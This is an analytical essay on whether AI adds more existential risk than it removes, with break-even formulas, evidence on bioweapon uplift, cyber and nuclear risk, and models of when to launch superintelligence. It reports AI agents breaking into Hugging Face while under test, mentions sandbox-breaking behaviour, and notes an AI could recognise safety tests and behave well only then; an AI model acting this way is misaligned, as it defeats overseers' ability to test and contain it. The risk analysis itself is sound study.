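AI is fairly clearly the most likely of these risks to cause extinction, but not clearly the most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Some writers on the EA Forum think the gap between AI and other causes of extinction is much wider. One participant in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued that even the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear weapons was too high, and estimates on the forum put extinction risks from causes other than AI many orders of magnitude lower. Such estimates depend on extrapolating far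 beyond any disaster on record. If they are right, AI accounts for nearly all of the risk of extinction, but they don't make the risk from AI itself any larger.

The size of that risk is much less certain than its rank. In the tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed about eightfold. In the smaller study, for which the institute picked people with opposing views, the final medians differed by a factor of about 170. Part of the disagreement is about catastrophic risks more generally, since people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens.

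The tournament's specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. Their largest disagreement about extinction as a ratio was over pathogens, where the specialists' estimate was more than 80 times the superforecasters'. Only seven specialists contributed to that estimate, so it is weak evidence for placing pandemics either near AI or far below it.

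## Whether AI removes more danger than it adds

AI could be the largest single risk and still make humanity safer overall if it prevented enough wars and pandemics, but it could also make those disasters more likely. A short calculation shows how much of the danger from other sources AI would have to remove to offset a given risk of its own.

### The break-even formula

Let b be the background risk over some period, f the share of it that AI would remove, and a the risk that AI itself brings. A society that doesn't build AI survives with probability 1 − b. A society that does build it has to survive AI, with probability 1 − a, and then whatever background risk remains, which is (1 − f)b. Building is safer if

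(1 − a) × (1 − (1 − f)b) > 1 − b

Solving for a gives

a < fb / (1 − (1 − f)b)

When the background risk is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the condition is roughly that AI adds less risk than it removes.

Removing AI from Ord's total of one in six leaves a background risk, b, of about 7% a century. (His other estimates add up to nearer 9%, because he rounded the total.) The table shows the highest AI risk that leaves a society no worse off if b is 7%.

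| Share of background risk removed | Break-even risk, one century | Break-even risk, three centuries |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7% | 20% |
| Half | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| A quarter | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

If Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI is right, AI adds more danger over one century than it removes, even if it removes every other danger. The same is true of the 20% risk that his figures imply if somebody builds superintelligence. Both conclusions still hold with a background risk of 9%.

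The three-century column applies the same 7% risk to each century but counts AI's risk only once. Without AI, the chance of destruction is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. If AI's own risk is 10%, it now lowers the total substantially by ending all the other danger, and slightly by halving it. If AI's own risk is 20%, the total stays roughly the same even if AI ends all the other danger. So two people with the same estimates for this century can reach opposite conclusions because one of them looks further ahead.

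The formula makes several assumptions:

- The dangers are independent, and all the disasters are equally bad.
- AI's help begins as soon as society survives its arrival.
- Without AI, nothing else reduces the background risk. This is generous to AI, especially over three centuries.
- Each danger counts once. If an AI helps a terrorist make a virus, that belongs either in a or in f, but not in both.

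The value of f can be negative. If AI made the other dangers a quarter worse, f would be −0.25 and the break-even risk would be below zero. Building AI would then make society less safe even if no AI ever tried to harm anyone.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar condition without the algebra: delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is more sceptical that AI would help, saying it isn't clear in advance whether AI would raise or lower the background risk. It adds that this hardly matters, because AI risk appears to be several orders of magnitude larger. But it cites a lifespan for humanity, at least a few hundred thousand years, that accounts only for natural hazards. Most background risk is man-made, and Ord's estimate of it is about as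 large as his estimate for AI.

Since f is an average over many dangers, the largest ones matter most. In Ord's list, engineered pandemics make up about 37% of the background risk, unforeseen man-made dangers another 37%, and other man-made dangers, such as permanent dystopia, 22%. Nuclear war is only about 1%, so an AI that made it impossible would justify an AI risk of only 0.1%. The weights are very different for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as pathogens to cause one.

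### Biology: what AI adds to the danger

The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a real laboratory in Massachusetts, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the rest to use both the internet and the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the misuse filters switched off.

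Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this result narrowly missed statistical significance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

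So the trial is evidence against a very large effect for beginners using those models, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The models helped so little partly because laboratory work takes practical skill, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. But the models also often gave wrong advice, according to an analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A more accurate chatbot would correct the wrong advice but mostly wouldn't make up for a lack of practical skill, so the trial is a weak guide to what models released since then can do.

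On digital tasks the effect is already much larger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and recent models on their own 55–61%. The novices evidently didn't get the full benefit of the models. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents matched or beat experts on tasks that combine biology with software, such as programming a laboratory robot. If robots take over more of the laboratory handling, novices' lack of manual skill will protect people less.

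Developers also test their own models. A model passes Anthropic's lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training produce a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as past the lower threshold but not the higher. Biologists who tried to misuse it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. They also found mistakes that a beginner would probably have missed, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more.

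Anthropic's November model, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that judgement but complains that nobody has said what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because each model does a little better than the last, and a company that never names a failing score can always conclude that the new model is still below the threshold. MCNAIR, in a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, wants outsiders to assess the risk independently.

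Some developers' evidence is weaker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it had few participants and one extreme result, and comparing two models gives little evidence of how either compares with no AI.

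Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project outside the tests. However, University of Cambridge research reported by The Irish Times (2026) found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to design explosives.

Biological attacks are rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts this point at the centre of the dispute. AI could increase the danger by giving more people those skills. To use invented numbers, suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the skills, the expected number of attackers is 0.001, but it rises to 1 if AI gives the skills to ten million people. The increase would be larger if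 people who already have the skills are less inclined to violence than average, as they may be. The need for laboratories, materials and patience would still stop many of the newly skilled.

### Biology: what AI has done to protect people

AI's clearest measured contribution to treatment in a pandemic came in 2020, when researchers at the company BenevolentAI used software that searched medical knowledge for links between drugs and diseases. They proposed that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help Covid patients. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, it later reduced deaths among people in hospital by about 13%, which is a real benefit but far from enough to stop a pandemic.

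AI has contributed less to vaccines than one might expect, because designing them is often the quick part. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Testing and authorising it took until December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only days. It would help more with a pathogen such as HIV, for which scientists don't already know what a vaccine should target.

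The Canadian company BlueDot, which uses AI to scan news and health reports, alerted its customers to an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but most governments took little action for weeks. More recently, the startup Radical Numerics has built a model that it says can recognise both natural and AI-designed pathogens. This would be valuable if it works, because monitoring usually looks for known pathogens.

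AI also helps scientists design new biological tools. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. In an exercise that Anthropic arranged, teams with AI had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Teams of general biologists did nearly as well as teams with plant specialists, and seven of the nine participants who answered said the task would have been impossible without the model. Growing resistant rice would take much more than a plan, so this evidence is about as strong as the evidence from tests of harmful planning. People who find those tests alarming should therefore find this exercise encouraging.

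Biology experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected the risk to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, which, taken literally, would make f equal to −4 for engineered pandemics. But they were estimating only the risk added by misuse, and left out any reduction from AI's improvements to vaccines or monitoring. They also thought that screening DNA orders and securing the models would bring the risk back to about 0.4%. So the sign of f for pandemics may depend more on ordinary safeguards than on AI's contributions to medicine.

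### Cyber security

In software security, AI has already done a lot both to reduce danger and to add to it. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) that successive Claude models had helped harden the Firefox browser all year, and that each round had left fewer, subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws. This is good news for Firefox, but it also shows that software that had already been checked several times still contained flaws that a stronger model could find, and that an attacker with that model could have found them too.

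Anthropic tries to give defenders a head start. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes offering a less restricted version of its model to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, while everyone else gets a version with safeguards. That head start lasts only until someone releases a comparable model without safeguards, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take months.

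AI's ability to attack computer systems has also grown quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, its first model to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

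Rushing to fix a flaw can break a working system, though delay leaves the flaw open. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage. But the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

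Experts expect cybercrime to grow however fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many panel members expected much of the increase to come from deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, which software patches can't prevent. So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that defenders have gained more from AI than attackers could still be true of software flaws.

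In the long run, defenders of well-maintained software may have the advantage, because a program has a finite number of flaws and its owner can search for them before releasing it. Old hospital equipment and power-station controls are harder to defend, because owners seldom update them and may have no supplier left to write the fix. Attacks on these systems could also kill people. Even so, a cyberattack is unlikely to destroy civilization directly, so cyber security affects existential risk mostly through other dangers, such as an AI escaping or an attack on nuclear command systems.

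### Nuclear war

AI could reduce the risk of accidental war by catching false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the error. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. Software that compared satellite, radar and other data might make such alarms much rarer.

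Fewer false alarms don't guarantee less danger. Suppose a system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers have a one in a hundred chance of mistaking it for a real attack and launching. The risk of an accidental launch is 0.1% a year. If AI cuts the alarms to one a century, but officers trust the new system so much that they act on one false alarm in five, the risk doubles to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the risk depends on how officers respond to alarms as well as on the system's accuracy.

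AI might also advise leaders during a crisis. A good adviser could point out that an enemy's movements look defensive, or find a compromise that nobody had considered. But AI could also escalate a conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The experiment is weak evidence about today's systems, because the models are now old and no real leader would hand over the decision like this, but it is a reason to test an AI adviser before relying on it. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't cover AI advice, which could shape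 a decision that a person still formally makes.

The threat to deterrent forces is harder to fix with a rule. A country is less likely to suffer a nuclear attack if it could strike back, and missile submarines give it that ability because they are hard to find. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors to track them. If a country has eight submarines at sea and an enemy has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all eight is 0.4%. If the chance for each rises to 90%, the chance of finding all eight rises to 43%. Britain and France may have only one submarine on patrol at a time, in which case the same improvement in tracking would raise the chance of finding their whole force at sea from 50% to 90%.

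A government that feared losing its submarines might launch sooner in a crisis. Geist and Lohn pointed out in RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that suspicion alone could be enough, even if the government were wrong about the technology. They also thought AI could make war less likely by improving countries' knowledge of one another's forces. Nobody has enough evidence to say which effect is larger, so f for nuclear war could be negative.

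### Climate, asteroids and supervolcanoes

Climate change has at least some figures to compare. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that only store photographs or run websites. The agency projected 300 million tonnes by 2035, or up to 500 million if AI grows very fast.

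Against this, the agency calculated that existing uses of AI in industry, transport and buildings could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is around three to five times the emissions AI would add. But the savings are modelled, and the agency saw no sign that companies were on course to adopt these uses widely enough to achieve them. The measured cases are much smaller. In 2016, for example, Google reported that AI control had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Cheaper energy services can also lead people to use more of them, which would cancel part of the gain.

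AI's effects on the climate, good or bad, don't change the existential comparison much. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, so even an AI that solved climate change would justify adding at most a 0.1% existential risk. Someone who also cares about heat deaths and failed harvests has a stronger reason to want the emissions savings.

There is even less to gain from preventing natural disasters. Ord's upper figure for all natural risks is 1 in 2,000 per century, or 0.05%. At that rate, the danger would take about 21,000 years to add up to 10%. AI could help astronomers find asteroids, but NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, without anything close to superintelligence. Supervolcanoes are harder because nobody knows how to stop an eruption, though AI might help to forecast one or to grow food under a darkened sky. A society in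 no other danger could work on these problems for thousands of years before they justified taking a 1% risk from AI.

### What superintelligence would have to do

The discussion so far covers present AI systems and modest extensions of them. Present systems have found software flaws, helped identify a useful drug and cut some electricity bills, but these achievements don't come close to removing half of the background risk. People who expect AI to make humanity much safer are mostly thinking of superintelligence, and their evidence is an argument about what greater intelligence could achieve.

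The argument is plausible for pandemics. A superintelligence might design broad vaccines, run the factories that make them and monitor the whole world for new pathogens. Some of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied went further and imagined AI sending life to other planets, so that a disaster on Earth wouldn't end all life. That would protect some form of life, but the version in which synthetic organisms are printed from stored DNA wouldn't help the people still on Earth.

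The case that AI removes more danger than it adds is weaker for the other large items in Ord's list. Nobody can say how much AI would reduce dangers that nobody has foreseen, and faster science could bring them sooner. AI may make permanent dystopia more likely, because surveillance that would catch every bioterrorist would also catch every dissident. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Most authoritarian governments eventually fall, but a superintelligence might help one to last.

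Suppose, then, that a superintelligence removes 80% of the danger from engineered pandemics, leaves the unforeseen dangers as they are, and makes dystopia and similar outcomes half as likely again. Using the shares in Ord's list,

f = 0.37 × 0.8 − 0.22 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19

With a background risk of 9%, the break-even risk is about 1.8% over one century. Even great success against pandemics would therefore justify much less AI risk than Ord estimates. To bring f close to 1, a superintelligence would also have to prevent unknown dangers and tyranny, without imposing tyranny itself.

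### Help that arrives late

The formula counts AI's help from the first day, but an attacker may need only one working copy of a model, while defence often requires thousands of hospitals, laboratories and governments to change what they do. RAND (2026) recommends nine layers of protection against AI-assisted biological attacks, from screening customers who order risky materials to responding faster to outbreaks. It warns that some would take years to build and that several would be much less effective if only the United States adopted them.

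Poor countries may wait longest to benefit from AI-designed treatments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that many forecasters doubted these treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, because weak health systems and poverty keep those deaths high. An epidemic that starts where nobody is testing can still spread worldwide.

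Safeguards can also delay AI's help in reducing other risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August 2026 Anthropic had made the model block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the filters were stopping legitimate work. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology, which are among the fields where a misused answer could do the most harm, but where someone developing a vaccine or an antidote might also need the model. Giving vetted researchers a less restricted version reduces this conflict, but excludes anyone who can't pass the vetting.

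The expert estimates for man-made epidemics show how much harm a delay in better defences could do. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.3% without AI, and that AI raises it to 1.5% for ten years, until better defences bring it down permanently to 0.1%. During those ten years AI adds 0.12 expected epidemics. Afterwards it prevents 0.002 a year, so it takes another 60 years to prevent as many as it added. If the defences were ready in one year instead of ten, it would take six.

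This disadvantage varies by threat. Firefox can update itself on millions of computers, so a flaw that AI finds may be gone from most of them within days. Some harms are also slow to bring about, and most novices in the 2025 trial failed even with the models' help. The delay matters most for engineered pandemics, because defences take years to build and a single release could start one.

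## When to build: the risk of waiting against the risk of acting

The break-even calculations compared building superintelligence now with never building it. Several researchers have instead tried to calculate when another year of waiting stops being worthwhile. Their answers range from immediately to decades from now, mostly because they count different losses from waiting.

### Binder's rule

Damon Binder published one of the simplest models of when to launch superintelligence in 2021, and Bostrom cites it among the earlier work on the question. Binder assumes that humanity faces a constant background hazard rate, r. In his model, a launch either causes extinction or succeeds, and success permanently ends the background hazard. Safety work makes a launch less risky over time.

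Let x be the risk that a launch after t years fails. Humanity comes through if it survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds, which has the probability

e^(−rt) × (1 − x)

The first factor is the chance of surviving t years of background danger, which shrinks by a proportion r each year. The second factor is the chance of a successful launch, which grows as x falls. Waiting therefore helps as long as the second factor grows by a proportion greater than r each year.

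To get a number, suppose safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of λ a year. The chance of success then grows by λx a year, which is λx / (1 − x) in proportion. The best time to launch is when this equals r:

λx / (1 − x) = r, so x = r / (r + λ)

This x is the largest risk worth taking. The table assumes that λ is 10% a year and that a launch today would carry the 20% risk of catastrophe implied by Ord's figures.

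| Background hazard rate | Acceptable risk | Best wait | Chance of coming through after that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% a year | 9% | 8 years | 84% |

Ord's estimates for the dangers other than AI come to roughly 0.1% a year, so someone who shares his views and expects safety work to go this well should wait about 30 years. The wait would be longer if superintelligence removed only part of that danger. If it removed only 19%, as in the earlier example of an AI that prevents most pandemics but helps tyrants, each year of waiting would add about a fifth as much risk, because most of the danger would continue after the launch anyway. The acceptable risk would then be 0.2% and the best wait about 47 years.

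The model also implies that someone should launch eventually, however dangerous launching is, because a constant hazard makes extinction certain in the long run. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the hazard never falls. A society that made war and pandemics much rarer by other means could keep waiting.

A government that fears a nuclear attack would accept more risk from AI than is best for humanity. It may see a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction even if humanity's yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. Each year of waiting then seems ten times as dangerous to the government, so it would launch AI once the risk from AI fell to 9%, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until that risk fell to 1%.

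Binder therefore concluded that spreading a safety technique could backfire. Suppose a launch carries a 12% risk, too high even for the frightened government, and researchers publish a method that cuts the risk to 8%. The government now launches, at about eight times the risk that is best for humanity. But suppose that without the method, ordinary safety work would have cut the risk to 9% within three years, and the government would have launched then. Publishing does harm only if something better would have happened during those three years, such as a treaty or a launch by a more careful developer.

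### Ordinary deaths as the cost of waiting

Bostrom's 2026 models have a similar structure, but in them the main loss from waiting is the ordinary death of people now alive. As in his go/no-go calculation, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence (m₀) and a 1 in 1,400 chance after a successful launch (m₁). If the aim is to maximize expected years of life, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

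x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

This is almost Binder's rule with m₀ in place of r. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the acceptable risk is about 19%, compared with 1% in the first row of the table above. It is higher because the loss in this model is a person's death rather than extinction, and the 2.5% yearly chance of dying is 25 times the yearly chance of extinction.

The next table gives the best wait in years, calculated from Bostrom's formula. (For yearly progress of g, λ is −ln(1 − g).)

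| Risk of launching today | 1% safety progress a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

In the 50% row, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. At 1% a year, waiting lowers the risk by about half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5% of people die. At 90% a year, the risk falls so quickly that waiting beyond the second year gains little. The longest waits are at rates in between, when safety work is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to finish.

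The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left and that a child is as likely to die this year as a 90-year-old. But about 62 million people die each year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population. The best moment to launch depends on the death rate at that moment, so with 10% safety progress the acceptable risk today is about 6%, not 19%. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, but the best wait from a 50% risk would still be around 15 years instead of nine.

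Bostrom also varies people's preferences. The figures below, also calculated from his formulas, start from a 50% risk and 10% progress a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
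| People dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting favours waiting here because most of the benefit of a successful launch is centuries of later life, which now count for less, while the years that a failed launch would take away are close. A better life after the launch favours speed, but even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about three and a half years, because launching sooner doesn't help the people the launch kills. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch instead, since impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

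### Reaching the capability, then pausing

These calculations assume that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom's multiphase model drops both assumptions. In phase 1, nobody has AGI, and researchers can study only weaker systems. Phase 2 starts when developers have AGI but haven't deployed it. They can test the real system and use it in safety research, so progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that as they run out of problems they know how to solve.

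An invented example shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose AGI arrives with a 20% risk, and safety work then cuts the risk at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next year, and 10% a year afterwards. The risk falls to about 11% after three months and to under 6% after 15. For the 10% rate that follows, Bostrom's basic formula gives an acceptable risk of 19%. The remaining risk is already below that, so waiting longer would do more harm than good. Waiting the same 15 months before AGI existed, with progress at 10% a year, would have cut the risk only from 20% to about 17.5%.

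In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker can also speed up phase 1 (building the system), doing so is often best, because the quick safety gains come only once the system exists. In one case where AGI would normally arrive after five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start.

This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards the capability and then slow down. The advice is risky if the developer might be unable to slow down, because rivals are close behind or investors want revenue. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, arriving 3.7 years early raises a 20% risk to about 30%, and a developer who can't pause loses the period that was supposed to remove the extra risk.

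Bostrom gives another reason to keep the pause short. Systems just below AGI could help people make weapons or set off a war, and he thinks that if death rates change suddenly at that stage, they are more likely to rise than fall.

### Adding safety tests

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, averaging 50%. The developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk.

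By the time of the first test, the average risk is 40%. A system that passes was probably one of the safer ones, so by Bayes' rule the average falls to about 24%. If the system fails, the average rises to about 64%. Developers can therefore launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, which they couldn't do if the launch date were fixed in advance. For systems that start out fairly safe, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two.

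The tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and in the model they improve the expected outcome only slightly. Bostrom thinks real tests could help more by showing researchers what to fix. They could also help less, because an AI that recognises a test and behaves well during it will pass too often.

### Growing through the dangerous period

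Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress in general would usually make humanity safer, even if the danger per year rises at first. One reason is that a society that advances faster spends less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones.

Suppose technology is safe for another 20 years, then brings a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction for 100 years, and then becomes safe for good. The total risk is about 39%. If technology develops twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the dangerous stage lasts 50 years and the total falls to 22%. But that stage also begins in year 10 rather than year 20, so by year 20 there is already a 5% chance of extinction instead of none.

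Their other reason is that rich societies will pay more for safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to someone who already has plenty and a better future is more worth protecting. The yearly risk could then rise and later fall as technology advances. Pollution has followed this pattern, which economists call a Kuznets curve, in some countries as they grew richer. In his original 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity might now be near the top of the curve, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing that.

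Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) presents a later version, in which the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk. This holds only if a risky technology already exists, because if standing still were perfectly safe, any risky progress would add danger. Standing still isn't safe now, since thousands of nuclear warheads are in service.

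The argument has limits, most of which its proponents name:

- Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it can fail if governments are extremely bad at turning wealth into safety.
- It can also fail if speed itself adds enough to the total risk.
- In the 2020 model, if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable at any speed.

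The second limit matters most for superintelligence, because speed doesn't reduce a transition risk as it does a state risk. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, reaching superintelligence five years early makes the transition about 1.7 times as dangerous. The 2024 argument also concerns progress that speeds up equally in all sectors, so it gives little support to companies that invest heavily in more capable AI while safety research lags behind.

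### The rate of safety progress

Nobody has measured λ, the rate of safety progress. In Bostrom's model, a launch with a 50% risk should happen immediately if progress is 1% a year, but should wait nine years if it is 10%. Both rates are plausible, and there is no record of making superintelligences safer to help us choose between them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner face a similar problem because their result depends on how much safety a rich society can buy.

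Well-informed people disagree sharply about how much to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that people can make AI's risks very small with the right choices, though he now wants to slow down enough to do it. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that many years of slowdown are needed. The group's forecasters don't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

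Amodei also objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build it. In the timing models, the risk can change, but it falls over time whether a company spends the year on safety or on a larger model. During a real delay, the risk could rise if the system available at the end is more capable and harder to control than the one developers held back.

### Many decision-makers and no single launch

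Bostrom says that nobody has full control over the date. Several companies and at least two governments are deciding at the same time, and none of them can count on the others to wait. According to a commenter in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman made the similar objection that the paper treats safety policy as though all of humanity chose it together.

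Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Sam Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called for a coordinated slowdown and compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

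A leader can still pause for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom considers this option relatively attractive because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In the invented example above, a six-month pause would cut the risk from 20% to about 9.5%. Getting below 6% would take another nine months, and the leader would need its rivals' agreement for that extra time.

A country may have somewhat more room to wait than a company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. That weakens the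 claim that a pause would simply give China the lead, but it doesn't show that a country could wait the decades that Binder's rule can call for.

The models also have a single launch, before which superintelligence does no harm. Bostrom expects the reasoning to carry over to gradual deployment. It carries over less well to his pause, because a system can still act before it is deployed. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into another company. Companies also use new AI models internally to build the next ones, so a system could speed up AI research during the months set aside for making it safe.

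### Six weeks

Anthropic's recent delay shows how far current practice is from these models. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

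The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, three more days would reduce a 20% risk to 19.98%. Even if safety work removed 90% a year, the risk would only fall to 19.6%.

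That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. The company gets six weeks, not three days, to prepare this model, and a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Better protection against theft is useful whenever dangerous capabilities arrive. But the timing models are about when the world faces superintelligence, and the delay hardly changes that date.

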